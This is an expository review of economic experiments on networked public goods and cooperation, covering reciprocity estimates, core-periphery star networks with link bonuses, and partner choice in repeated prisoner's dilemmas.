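The coefficient on direct reciprocity may not measure a preference. A selfish player may return a favour because she expects her partner to stop sharing if she doesn't. The model can't distinguish this motive from a taste for returning favours, because its players consider only the current round and the one before it. The final round could help to separate the two, since a selfish player then has no future sharing to protect. If the weight on direct reciprocity stayed high in that round, preferences would be the better explanation.

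### What the survey answers add

After the games, participants rated six statements about reciprocity and three about trust. Solimine and Boosey combined the answers using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. This produced three scores:

- The trust score rises with agreement that one can generally trust people, and falls with agreement that nobody is reliable or that strangers call for caution.
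- Overall reciprocity rises with all six reciprocity statements, including those about taking revenge and returning insults.
- Positive reciprocity rises with the three statements about returning favours and falls with the three about retaliation.

The two reciprocity scores together captured over 70% of the variation in the answers to those six statements. Solimine and Boosey then let each person's weights depend on her scores. The next table shows how much a weight changes with each additional point on a score. The values with names are sums of two printed estimates, except in the last row, which gives single estimates.

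| | Trust | Overall reciprocity | Positive reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, without names | +1.95 | −2.97 | −6.92 |
| Cost, with names | 0.00 | +1.45 | −2.65 |
| Generalised reciprocity, without names | +2.13 | +4.29 | −8.65 |
| Generalised reciprocity, with names | +2.48 | −2.01 | +0.71 |
| Direct reciprocity, with names | +3.15 | +3.29 | −2.35 |

People with high trust scores were more careful about costs when they couldn't see who gave to them. Solimine and Boosey connect this to Glaeser and colleagues' finding that survey questions about trust predict trustworthiness better than they predict trust in others. People with high trust scores did respond more to what they received, although the p-value for that estimate is 0.099.

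The term "positive reciprocity" is somewhat misleading. People who scored high on it paid much less attention to costs, and without names their giving depended less on what they had received. That resembles unconditional generosity more than returning favours. Solimine and Boosey suggest that these people share first because they expect others to reciprocate.

Only three of the 15 estimates involving the scores have p-values below 0.05, and all three describe behaviour without names. None of the nine estimates of how names change the role of a trait meets that threshold. Because the survey came last, the answers may also partly reflect the game. Someone whose partners had just stopped sharing might well report less trust in people.

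### How well simulated groups match the real ones

Solimine and Boosey checked the model by using it to simulate 1,000 groups, half with names and half without, and repeating their earlier regressions on the simulated data. The results below are in the same units as the earlier treatment effects.

| | Real groups | Simulated, without traits | Simulated, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of names on contributions, per player | +3.9 tokens | +5.6 | +4.4 |
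| Effect on recipients, per player | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Effect on efficient structure | +37.5 points | +45.9 | +44.9 |
| Effect on reciprocity | +0.025 | +0.039 | +0.038 |
| Contribution trend without names, per round | −0.16 tokens | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Reciprocity trend with names, per round | +0.0014 | −0.0001 | +0.0007 |

The model reproduces the direction of the main effects, and the version with traits comes close on contributions and recipients. Solimine and Boosey point out that they did not fit the model directly to most of these outcomes, but the outcomes come from the same groups used to estimate it. Estimating the model on some groups and predicting the outcomes of the others would be a harder test.

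The simulations mostly fail to reproduce the decline in contributions. Without names, real contributions fell about four times as fast as in the simpler simulation and almost eight times as fast as in the one with traits. The simpler simulation also fails to reproduce the rise in reciprocity with names, and that rise is some of the best evidence that players were finding reliable partners. These failures are not surprising because the weights in the model never change, so it can capture learning about the costs of sharing or loss of interest near the end only through habit and responses to the previous round.

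### What if people were more trusting or more reciprocal?

Finally, Solimine and Boosey simulated what would happen if everyone's score on one trait rose by one standard deviation. They ran 10,000 simulations for each condition.

More trust improved all the outcomes with names but had a mild negative effect without them. More overall reciprocity substantially increased links and contributions without names but made groups with names less efficient. More positive reciprocity increased sharing in both conditions.

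The trait estimates help explain this pattern. The next table shows how much one more point on each score multiplies the likelihood of sharing everything with one person, relative to contributing nothing. As before, the calculation leaves out habit, and a "gift" is 16 tokens from one person.

| | Trust | Overall reciprocity | Positive reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without names, after receiving nothing | 0.68 | 1.81 | 3.99 |
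| Without names, after a gift | 0.79 | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| With names, sharing with someone after receiving nothing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| With names, returning a gift to its giver | 2.33 | 1.31 | 1.08 |

With names, overall reciprocity makes people more likely to return a gift but less likely to give first. Existing partnerships become stronger, while new ones are harder to start and broken ones harder to repair. Positive reciprocity, by contrast, hardly affects whether people return gifts but makes them more willing to share when they have received nothing.

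Solimine and Boosey attribute the harm from overall reciprocity to punishment, but the model has no separate term for punishment. When a partner gives nothing, the direct reciprocity term is zero, so a player who wants to hurt him looks the same as one who no longer has a reason to give. The punishment interpretation comes mainly from the survey statements about revenge.

The simulations show what the estimated model implies, but the experiment didn't change anyone's trust or reciprocity to test those implications. People with different scores may also differ in ways the survey missed, such as how well they understood the game, so teaching someone to agree that "one can trust people" wouldn't necessarily make her play like those who already believed it. Solimine and Boosey also give no margins of error for the simulated outcomes, although these depend on how names change the role of each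 trait, for which there is only weak evidence.

Badev's simulations of teenage smoking evaluate a more definite policy. In one, raising the price of tobacco reduces smoking more when teenagers can change their friends than when their friendships are fixed. That result also depends on a model, but a government can raise tobacco prices, and the model estimates how teenagers respond. Solimine and Boosey suggest that platforms might promote certain traits through marketing or priming, but they don't specify what message would do this or how large its effect would be.

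An experimenter could test the idea by giving randomly chosen groups a message that encourages returning favours, then checking whether both their survey answers and their sharing change. Surveying people before they play and grouping them by their scores would show how groups of trusting or reciprocal people behave, but not whether anyone can make people more trusting or reciprocal.

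## Paying for access to other people's contributions

Selfish players share nothing in Solimine and Boosey's game, but they may share when users pay for the links. Someone who writes a program for her own use can leave it online with no further effort, and others can spend an afternoon learning to use it instead of months writing their own. However, most people would rather use someone else's program than write one.

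### Sharing on a fixed network

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied networks whose links already exist and cost nothing. Each player decides how many units of a good to produce, and benefits from her own units and her neighbours'.

In van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment, the first unit a player has access to is worth 92 points to her, the second 60, the third 25, the fourth 19, and each later one 3 or less. A unit costs 55 points to produce. A player on her own makes two units and earns 152 − 110 = 42 points. She doesn't make a third because it would cost her 55 points and bring her 25.

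Now suppose four players form a star, in which the only links are between one central player and each of the other three. If the centre makes two units, the others have all they want and make nothing. The centre earns 42 points and the others earn 152 each. If each of the other three makes two units instead, the centre has access to six and makes nothing. She earns 202 and they earn 42 each. In both cases, nobody can gain by changing her own production, but the group earns 498 points in the first case and 328 in the second.

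These players can't tell from theory alone which outcome to expect. Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested Bramoullé and Kranton's game on several networks. According to *Superstars Need Social Benefits* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2013), participants found it very difficult to coordinate, although their behaviour on the star and the complete network partly confirmed the theory.

### Why only a few people produce

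Galeotti and Goyal (2010) let players choose their links as well as their production, all at the same time. A player i who produces xᵢ units and pays for ηᵢ links earns

πᵢ = f(xᵢ + the production she has access to) − c xᵢ − k ηᵢ

Here f(y) is the value of access to y units, c is the cost of producing a unit, and k is the fee for a link. In some versions only the person who pays for a link gains access, while in others both people do.

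A person on her own would produce an amount ŷ, which is two units in the example above. In equilibrium, everyone has access to at least ŷ, since anyone with less would produce more. Anyone who produces has access to exactly ŷ, since she would produce less if she had access to more.

Together, the people who receive links produce exactly ŷ. If they produced more, others would need to link to only some of them and would choose the largest producers, so the smallest would receive no links. If they produced less, they would not have enough themselves and would produce more. Everyone else produces nothing and links to all of them, because linking is cheaper than producing.

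The result is a core-periphery network, with a few producers in the core and everyone else linked to them. If the core is one person, the network is a star. The argument covers only equilibria in which any player who changed strategy alone would be worse off, and it requires that a link cost less than producing ŷ oneself.

The fee limits the size of the core. A link saves the user the cost of making the same units herself, so it's worth paying for only if the other person makes more than k/c units. Since the producers make ŷ units between them, there must be fewer than cŷ/k producers. At a fee of 70, the limit in the example is 110/70, or about 1.6, so there can be only one producer. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the group, which is why Galeotti and Goyal called their paper *The Law of the Few*.

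### A star of four

Suppose four players form such a star at a fee of 70, and only the person who pays for a link benefits from it. The table shows what happens if the centre contributes different amounts and the other three, her followers, contribute nothing.

| Units the centre makes | Centre earns | Each follower earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 82 | 288 |
| 3 | 12 | 107 | 333 |
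| 4 | −24 | 126 | 354 |
| 5 | −76 | 129 | 311 |

The first row shows the equilibrium. The centre earns 42, the same as she would alone, while each follower pays 70 for units that would have cost her 110 to make. If nobody linked and everyone made two units, the group would earn only 168.

The group would do best if the centre made four units. Her third unit costs 55 but is worth 25 to each of the four players, a gain of 45 for the group. But she bears the whole cost, so she would lose 30 points by making it.

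Whether production above the equilibrium level raises or lowers efficiency also depends on who in the network makes the additional unit. If a follower in the equilibrium star made one, she would pay 55 points for a unit worth 25, and nobody else would have access to it, so the group would lose 30 points.

### Nobody wants to be the centre

A group of four can form four such stars, and each player prefers the three in which someone else is the centre. If they all decide at once, they have no obvious way to settle who should be the centre.

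Calford and Chakraborty (2021) isolate the problem with a simpler game in *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Each of four players either takes a safe 24 points or links to another player. A link earns 30 points if the other player took the safe option and 10 if not. Taking the safe option is like producing a good, because others can benefit from it by linking.

If the four chose simultaneously, there would again be four stars in equilibrium, each with one producer earning 24 points and three followers earning 30 each. Suppose the players can't agree on which star to form and each chooses at random, with probabilities that make both options equally attractive. Each would then take the safe option with probability 0.7, and the chance that exactly one did so would be under 8%. They would average 24 points each, the same as if they had ignored one another, compared with 28.5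 in a star.

In the experiment, the four players moved in turn and saw all earlier choices. If players are selfish and reason backwards from the end, the first three should link to the last player and leave the production to her. She should then take the safe option, because refusing would cut her earnings from 24 to 10. Play followed this pattern less than 5% of the time. The first player linked to the last one in only 16% of rounds and usually took the safe option herself.

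The first player had reason to be cautious, because linking to the last player is worthwhile only if she is at least 70% sure of a return. She may worry that the last player will resent being the lowest earner and refuse to produce. Or she may trust the last player but suspect that the two players in between don't. If either of them takes the safe option, the last player will link to that person instead, and the first player will get 10.

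Calford and Chakraborty separated these worries by changing the rules. In one version, once the first player had linked to someone, the other two had to link to the same person, so their opinions no longer mattered. They estimate from the first players' choices across all versions that 65% of participants trusted the last player but did not expect others to share that trust. Only 7% trusted the last player and expected others to do the same.

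These doubts need not reduce the group's earnings. If the first player takes the safe option and the others link to her, the group earns 114 points, the same as in the predicted outcome, but with a different person in the centre. When players take turns, later players can see who produced first, so the group can form a star even if its members' reasoning is quite different from that assumed in the theory.

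Players who choose simultaneously have no such help. *Growing Stars* (Rong and Houser, 2015) tested a version in which four players each either produced or did not. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, equilibrium networks appeared in only about 13% of cases in the baseline condition. Stars became more common when Rong and Houser restricted players' choices.

In van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment, groups without any reward for the centre played 75 rounds with the same partners, but even in the last 25 they formed a star only about 10% of the time. Usually two or three people made two units each. Over the whole experiment, players in groups of four averaged 33.4 points per round, and those in groups of eight averaged 38.9. Both averages were below the 42 points a player could have earned by making two units and linking to nobody.

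Taking turns as the centre would have been fair and profitable, with average earnings of 72 points in a group of four, but no group managed it. Players would have had to agree on an order without talking and then keep producing when their turns came.

### Competing to be the centre

Van Leeuwen and colleagues changed these incentives by adding a bonus for each incoming link. The bonus might represent prestige, job prospects or advertising income. The main experiment had 240 participants in fixed groups of four or eight, with a bonus of 0, 22 or 66 points per link. Another 80 took part in the control conditions described below. A link always cost its maker 70 points, so even the largest bonus did not fully offset the link's cost to the group.

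The bonus doesn't change the equilibria of a single round, because a player can't influence who links to her in that round. Over several rounds, however, people can move their links to whoever has been producing most, so players compete for links.

In a group of four with a bonus of 66, a centre who makes two units earns 240 points, including bonuses, while each follower earns 82. If a follower makes three units, she can expect the other two followers to switch to her, which would earn her 177 − 165 + 132 = 144. The centre therefore has to make more to keep her position. If the centre makes three units, a challenger who makes four would earn 108, one point more than as a follower. If the centre makes four, a challenger who makes five would earn 56, compared with 126 as a follower, so the contest should stop at four units.

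Van Leeuwen and colleagues call an outcome "challenge-free" if nobody has reason to contest it. Their prediction depends on how much a challenger can win, which is the bonus multiplied by the number of followers who might switch. With a bonus of 22 in a group of four, a challenger can win only 44 points, too little to justify a challenge even when the centre makes two units. In a group of eight, the same bonus can bring 132 points, as much as the larger bonus can in a group of four. With the larger bonus in a group of eight, a challenger can win 396 points, and the contest should continue until the centre makes eight units.

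These are the results. Production is the centre's average in rounds with a star, and the earnings exclude bonuses.

| Players | Bonus | Predicted production | Actual production | Stars in last 25 rounds | Earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No stable star | 1.83 | 9% | 33.4 |
| 8 | 0 | No stable star | 1.82 | 11% | 38.9 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 | 2.22 | 86% | 60.9 |
| 8 | 22 | 4 | 3.49 | 73% | 81.6 |
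| 4 | 66 | 4 | 3.61 | 53% | 59.7 |
| 8 | 66 | 8 | 7.07 | 86% | 67.9 |

The model predicts production well, including the similar levels in the two conditions where a challenger could win 132 points. It also explains why larger groups produced more. Where production fell slightly short of four units, this may be because challenging a centre who makes three is worth only one point.

Unlike in Horvath and Jia's experiment, bonuses raised earnings in every case, even after van Leeuwen and colleagues subtracted the bonuses themselves. In groups of four, tripling the bonus raised the amount players received in bonuses from 15 to 46 points per round but did not increase their other earnings. In groups of eight, tripling it reduced their other earnings from 81.6 to 67.9.

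Some of that fall came from overproduction. In a group of eight, as in a group of four, the best amount for the centre to make is four units, which gives the players in the larger group an average of 107 points each before bonuses. At eight units, the average drops to 88, which is still more than the 77 they would get if the centre made two units, the equilibrium amount in a single-round game.

The contest itself also cost a lot. In the groups of eight with the large bonus, the second-largest producer averaged four units during the first 25 rounds, at a cost of 220 points per round, or 27.5 per group member. Most of these units duplicated what the leader was providing. The rivals gave up only later, leaving one person in the centre.

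Once established, centres rarely made less for a short-term gain. They did so in only 12 of the 319 cases where they were making the predicted amount and could have gained this way. Over the next ten rounds or so, these players lost about seven times what they had gained, though 12 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The centre could also have produced a lot out of generosity or a sense of fairness, since she was receiving large bonuses. To test this, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave new groups the networks that earlier groups had formed. These players paid the same fees and received the same bonuses of 66 points per link, but couldn't change the links. In groups of four, centres made 2.00 units on average, compared with 3.61 when players chose their links. In groups of eight, they made 2.85, compared with 7.07.

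The comparison shows that a windfall alone did not make people produce much more. It doesn't fully rule out gratitude, because a centre might want to repay people who chose to link to her but feel no obligation to people the experimenter assigned. But gratitude would not explain why several members of a group overproduced at once in the early rounds, whereas competition explains both findings, since those members were rivals for the same links.

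A separate 2013 experiment by Van Leeuwen and colleagues supports the idea that rewards matter. Each link benefited both people it connected, and the bonus was 12 points. In the last ten rounds, groups formed a core-periphery network about 75% of the time with the bonus and 20% without it. Eleven of 14 groups settled on a stable network with the bonus, and three of 13 did without it.

### Cheaper links and scattered production

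Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, examined what happens when links become cheaper, as they have with the internet. They used Galeotti and Goyal's game as a model of people who can either look for information themselves or get it from others. Access to y units of information was worth y(29 − y) points, and producing a unit cost 5 points, so a person on her own would produce 12 units and earn 144 points. A link benefited both people, but only the one who made it paid the fee.

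The 152 participants played in groups of four that changed every round. During a round, they could continuously adjust their production and links while watching everyone else's. The round ended at a random moment between 105 and 135 seconds, and payment depended only on the production and links in place at that moment. Each participant played three paid rounds at each fee, not counting further rounds with unequal production costs.

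Theory allows up to four producers at a fee of 10, two at 24 and one at 36, but they should always make 12 units between them. The averages per group were:

| Fee | Links | Production | Earnings | Earnings in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 659 | 696 to 726 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 623 | 636 to 684 |
| 36 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 612 | 648 |

The typical player had access to exactly 12 units at every fee, as predicted. When links were cheap, people relied more on each other, produced less and earned more. But total production was always above 12 and rose with the fee, and groups earned less than in even the worst equilibrium. (The averages for the highest fee don't quite fit together. With that much production and that many links, the payoff formula allows only about 600 points.)

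These groups still earned more than the 576 points they would have earned without linking, whereas linking reduced earnings in van Leeuwen and colleagues' groups without bonuses. Being able to watch others and adjust immediately probably helped, because a player who saw that someone else was already producing enough could cut back before anything counted.

The extra production did not have the benefits it has at the centre of a star. With the lowest fee, groups earned 67 points less than in a star whose centre produces 12 units. By a rough calculation from the averages, the extra production accounts for about 16 of these points and the extra links for about 18. Most of the rest comes from some players having access to far more than 12 units and others to far less.

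The central players each made fewer than 12 units. With the lowest fee, those with links from at least two others made about 5 units each, while the other players made about 3. Goyal and colleagues argue that a central player, or hub, cuts her production as far as she can without losing her followers. Each follower then makes up the difference herself, so the total exceeds 12.

In a star with a fee of 10, the predicted earnings are 144 points for the hub and 194 for each follower. In the experiment, hubs earned more than the others, with an average of 174 points compared with 159. Because links benefited both people, a hub received what her followers produced without paying any fees. For example, if she makes 5 units and three followers make 3 each, she has access to 14 units and earns 185 points.

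Goyal and colleagues' model explains the rise in production better than it explains the hubs' earnings. In their examples with a single hub, she makes 10 units and each follower makes 2 at the lowest fee, while at the two higher fees she makes 7.2 and each follower makes 4.8. She would earn less than her followers at every fee. At the higher fees, she would also earn less than she could alone, because access to more than 15 units reduces a player's earnings in this experiment.

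An earlier version of the paper, *Individual Search and Social Networks* (Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2013), suggests another reason for the high production. It proposes that when links are expensive, followers stop linking to a hub who produces less, and produce for themselves instead. This fits the results at the highest fee, where only 71% of groups formed a connected network, compared with over 90% at the lower fees. It can't explain why production rose between fees of 10 and 24, since groups were at least as well connected at 24. The earlier version also suggests that players may enjoy being a hub or care about fairness, but the experiment did not test these motives.

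### When players differ

Differences between players can determine who should produce. In the earlier star of four with a fee of 70, suppose one player can make a unit for 20 points instead of 55. She will make three units whatever the others do, and earn 177 − 60 = 117. The others will link to her and earn 107 each. Nobody has to guess who will be the centre, and she no longer earns less than the others.

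A smaller difference may determine who becomes the centre without compensating her. In half of their conditions, Goyal and colleagues reduced one player's cost from 5 to 3 points per unit, so that she wanted 13 units instead of 12. If someone else were the centre, the low-cost player would add a unit. Because their link benefits both, the centre would then have 13 units, one more than she wants, and would cut back. The low-cost player would replace that unit too, and so on, until she was the main producer. The only equilibrium network is a star with the low-cost player at the centre. But at a fee of 10, she earns 169 points there, while her followers earn 198.

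People moved only part of the way towards this outcome. Across all three fees, when one person had links from all three others, that person was the low-cost player 57% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But at the lowest fee, groups formed about five links instead of three, and they produced almost the same total as groups in which everyone had equal costs.

*In search of stars*, by Goeree, Riedl and Ule, found a stronger effect in a game where players choose only links. The predicted stars formed often when some players had lower linking costs or were more valuable to others, but the equilibrium predictions failed completely when players were identical. Players in that game did not choose how much to produce, so a potential centre could not make her position more comfortable by producing less.

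Kinateder and Merlino (2017) extended the theory to players who differ in how much production costs them or how much they value the good, and again found core-periphery networks. In *Local public goods with weighted link formation*, Kinateder and Merlino (2022) allowed links to differ in strength, which leads to more precise predictions. Every active player either belongs to a core whose members are all linked to each other or is linked to every member of that core. A player's characteristics are also closely related to how much she produces and to her position in the network.

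Chen, Lane and McDonald tested the 2017 theory in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*. When they registered the experiment, they planned to recruit 304 students at two universities, spread over 12 conditions. Participants formed core-periphery networks, in line with the main predictions, and moved somewhat closer to equilibrium with practice.

The star of four suggests why their extra production and links reduced efficiency only some of the time. A third unit from the centre would add 45 points to the group's earnings, while an extra unit from a follower would reduce them by 30. An additional link between two people who already have all the units they want would waste the fee. Whether a group's overproduction is harmful therefore depends on who is overproducing, which total production can't show.

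Chen and colleagues suggest that in real networks, a few people produce most of the good because different people sort themselves into different roles. Testing this requires a comparison with identical players. Chen (2023) registered such an experiment in *Endogenous Network Formation in Local Public Goods with Homogenous Agents*, with groups of six and 20 rounds. Chen planned to reassign players' identifying labels at the start of every round. Nobody could then follow a productive player from one round to the next, so a contest like the one in van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment would have little chance to develop.

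## Keeping and dropping partners in repeated games

In the following experiments, a link commits two people to a repeated game with each other. Everyone can therefore lose partners, unlike in a core-periphery network, where only the few people in the core have followers to lose.

Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) uses a version in which a cooperator pays 50 points for each of her neighbours and each neighbour receives 100. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two linked cooperators each earn 50 points from their link, while a defector linked to a cooperator earns 100 and the cooperator loses 50.

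Unlike a contributor in the VCM, a player can choose only whether to cooperate, not how much to give, and her choice applies to all her current neighbours. Each neighbour receives the full benefit of her cooperation, so adding a partner doesn't reduce what the others get. If everyone in a group of 20 cooperates, a player earns 200 points a round with four neighbours and 950 with 19. In the generalised VCM under pure congestion, by contrast, extra links don't raise the group's maximum earnings. Higher earnings in these repeated games may therefore come from extra links rather than from more cooperation.

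### Can the loss of partners deter a selfish player?

Cutting a link hurts only the defector, whereas defecting in return also hurts others. How much the threat of losing a link worries him depends on how soon his neighbour can cut it.

In Rand and colleagues' experiment, the software randomly selected 10% of all pairs of players after every round in the slow condition and 30% in the fast one. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could then cut their link or, if they had none, create one. The other player could not refuse. The game continued with probability 0.8 after each round.

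A rough calculation based on these rules, which is not from the paper, assumes that a player's neighbours always cooperate but cut their links to her at the first opportunity if she defects. In the fast condition, each neighbour gets that opportunity with probability 0.15 per round, because the software picks the pair 30% of the time and the neighbour decides in half of those cases. The table shows the player's expected earnings from one existing link over the rest of the game.

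| Link updating | If she always cooperates | If she always defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 500 |
| Slow | 250 | 417 |
| Fast | 250 | 313 |

In every row, a selfish player earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Cutting old links would deter such a player from defecting only if the software picked at least half of all pairs in each round.

New links could make up the difference. If strangers link only to cooperators, a player who defects loses 200 points for each stranger who would have chosen her (250 points times the 0.8 probability of another round). That is more than she gains by exploiting three existing neighbours. At the start of the game, a player had about four neighbours and 15 strangers. On average, about two of those strangers would get the chance to link to her after the first round in the fast condition, but fewer than one in the slow condition. Players may therefore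 cooperate more to attract new partners than to keep existing ones. The actual incentive is weaker, however, because a defector could also impose links on cooperators.

### Fixed, slow and fast updating

Rand and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for groups averaging 20 players. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), a second analysis of the data, describes the design. Each network started with a random 20% of the possible links, and players always saw what their neighbours had done in the previous round.

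Cooperation declined when links between players were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them every round, and when players could update them only slowly. It stayed stable when players could update their links quickly, and in later rounds it was significantly higher than with fixed or slowly updated links. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form links to cooperators.

The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that people who had refused to give became twice as willing to cooperate after others excluded them. Exclusion may have caused this change, although some might have changed their minds anyway.

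Jordan and colleagues conclude that defectors in the fast condition were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. They suggest that these defectors wanted to attract new partners, which would fit the calculation above. But over all rounds, defectors in the fast condition were more likely to switch if more of their neighbours cooperated, and this relationship was about as strong as in the slow condition (coefficients of 1.48 and 1.50). Their conclusion therefore depends on how behaviour changed during the game. Their prediction that defectors would pay little attention to their neighbours applied only to the early rounds, when players were still forming many new links.

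### When players pick their own partners

In Rand and colleagues' experiment, the software picked the people with whom a player could make or break links. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose these people themselves. A player could cut any of her links without the other person's consent, but a new link required both people to agree. She could see the last five actions of everyone in the group, including people she wasn't linked to.

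Each group had 24 players, who started with five neighbours each and played 12 rounds. Depending on the version, players could change their links after every round, every three rounds or every six, making up to one, three or five changes each time. The slowest version allowed each player one change in the whole game, and the fastest allowed 55.

Wang and colleagues found that cooperation declined on fixed networks. When players could update their links every round or every three rounds, it stayed between 80% and 100% until the game was nearly over, then collapsed to the same level as on fixed networks. One change every three rounds was enough to increase cooperation significantly, and each further increase in the rate of updating had a smaller effect. They found no sign of the minimum updating rate that some theories predict.

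Cooperators finding each other does not fully explain the higher cooperation. When players could update their links every round or every three rounds, cooperation was higher from the start, before anyone could have changed a link. The late collapse also suggests that many people were cooperating to keep or attract partners, since partners are worth little near the end of the game.

These participants were unusually experienced, since only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the study's 94 games, an average of about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience, but newcomers might cooperate less readily in a first round. Some of the reported severalfold increase in earnings came from the extra links. If everyone cooperates, a player with 23 neighbours earns 4.6 times as much as a player with five.

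### Why people rarely cut links to defectors

Punishment by cutting links was surprisingly rare, with deletions making up only 10% of link changes. When players could update their links every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they got from defectors and seldom cut those links later. Cooperators were linked to each other more often than chance would predict, mainly because they avoided defectors and defectors proposed few links to them.

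Wang and colleagues explain this by the payoffs and tested the explanation by changing them. These are the points a player earns from each link:

| | Original game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator linked to a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator linked to a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector linked to a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Defector linked to a defector | 1 | −1 |

In the original game, a cooperator who can make one change gains 4 points a round by adding another cooperator and only 1 by dropping a defector. She gains little from dropping defectors even when she has no one left to add. If she has 20 cooperating neighbours and 3 defecting ones, she earns 77 points. Cutting the 3 links would raise this to 80, but defecting would raise it to 143. Many cooperators started defecting when they met a few defectors late in the game, and the rest of the group followed.

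In the modified game, cutting the same three links is worth 15 points a round, and defectors no longer profit from each other. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. Cooperation was also higher and lasted longer, even though cooperators now risked losing more. It exceeded 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds in seven of nine games. Letting players change all 23 of their possible links every round was no better than letting them change five. These comparisons are less certain than those for the original game because the modified version had only 12 games, including those on fixed networks.

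The right to leave a partner doesn't automatically make that partner cooperate. This right is more effective when staying with a defector is expensive, as it always is for the giver in the generalised VCM.

### What players need to know

In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) used four conditions to vary what players knew about other people's past actions and about who was linked to whom. According to a University of Cambridge summary, cooperation was almost twice as high when players could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only their neighbours'.

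Showing players the whole network as well did not change the overall level of cooperation, but it changed who cooperated with whom. Cooperators formed a community and left uncooperative people outside. Gallo and Yan found that members of this community earned more from their links with each other than members of the less cooperative community did from theirs. Seeing the whole network therefore seems to help cooperators separate from everyone else, while a record of past actions raises cooperation across the group.

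Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, varied how many past actions players could see. With longer records, cooperators were more likely to be linked to each other and their links lasted longer. But the level of cooperation was much the same as long as players could see at least the last action.

Cuesta and colleagues also found that a player's reputation was close to a weighted average of how often she had cooperated and what she did last. If two people have each cooperated in four of the last five rounds, the one who defected in the last round has the worse reputation. A defector can therefore repair some of the damage in a single round, which gives him a reason to return to cooperation.

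Information seems to increase cooperation less when people can't use it to choose partners. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the results of their own games, while others saw those of the whole group. The extra information did not increase cooperation.

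*Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) found that costly information can hurt cooperation in dynamic networks.

### When a defection may be an accident

Even a visible record can mislead, for example if someone fails to deliver what she intended. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* with 384 students in Singapore, in 32 groups of 12. Each group played at least 25 rounds, and after that the game had a 50% chance of ending. All members of a group started linked to each other.

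In each round, the software picked either 9% or 50% of the pairs. Both members of a linked pair could cut the link, and unlinked players could form one if both agreed. In half of the groups, the software reversed each action with a probability of 15%. Players knew this, but they saw only what others had actually done, not what they had intended. The averages for rounds 2 to 21 were:

| Pairs picked per round | Actions reversed | Pairs linked and both intending to cooperate | Group's total points per round |
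|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | None | 25.5% | 56.3 |
| 9% | 15% | 14.4% | −20.3 |
| 50% | None | 28.5% | 96.1 |
| 50% | 15% | 19.8% | 21.0 |

Random reversals significantly reduced cooperation and earnings at both speeds. Earnings would have fallen even if nobody had changed their intentions or links. In this game, two linked cooperators together gain as much as two linked defectors lose, and a mixed pair breaks even. Reversing 15% of actions would therefore have reduced a group's total by 30%, from 96.1 to about 67 points in the fast condition. The actual total was 21, so most of the loss of earnings came from how people reacted to the reversals.

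In the fast condition, players were significantly less likely to cut links to people with poor records and more likely to propose links to them. People who had cooperated in the first round no longer ended up linked mainly to each other. Cooperators also became more likely to defect when few of their neighbours had defected, perhaps because they could pass it off as an accident.

Some of this forgiveness went further than the reversals could justify. Someone who always intends to cooperate has a 16% chance of showing two or three defections in her last five actions, so a mixed record deserves some benefit of the doubt. Her chance of showing four or five is only about 0.2%, yet players were also more lenient towards people with records that bad. Very few of those people could have been merely unlucky, though some may have been conditional cooperators retaliating against somebody else.

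Gallo and colleagues also compared cutting links with the older method of punishing a defector by defecting in return. In all conditions, cooperators were more likely to switch to defection when more of their neighbours had defected. This response was weaker in the fast condition, although the difference was only marginally significant without reversals. People who could cut links often apparently relied less on retaliation, which also hurts innocent neighbours. Unlike the VCM with punishment, neither method required people to pay to fine someone.

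### A failure to replicate the effect of speed

Faster updating did not significantly increase cooperation in this experiment. Without reversals, the difference between the fast and slow conditions had a P-value of 0.345 for cooperation and 0.182 for earnings. Gallo and colleagues say they could not replicate the strong effect found by Rand and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

The experiment had eight groups per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and all the differences were in the expected direction. The averages also suggest that fast updating removed bad links. Without reversals, about 37% of links in the slow condition joined two people who intended to cooperate, compared with 51% in the fast condition. Both conditions had a similar number of these links, but players in the fast condition had fewer links of other kinds.

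Players in the slow condition may also have been able to change links often enough to get most of the benefit of choosing partners. If a player always defected and her partners cut their links to her at the first opportunity, each link would last an average of about ten of the 25 rounds. In Rand and colleagues' fast condition, it would last about three of an expected five. Relative to the length of the game, defectors would lose partners sooner in Gallo and colleagues' slow condition than in Rand and colleagues' fast one. Wang and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first few opportunities to change links, so more frequent opportunities might add little. Gallo and colleagues had no groups with fixed links, so their results don't show that choosing partners is useless.

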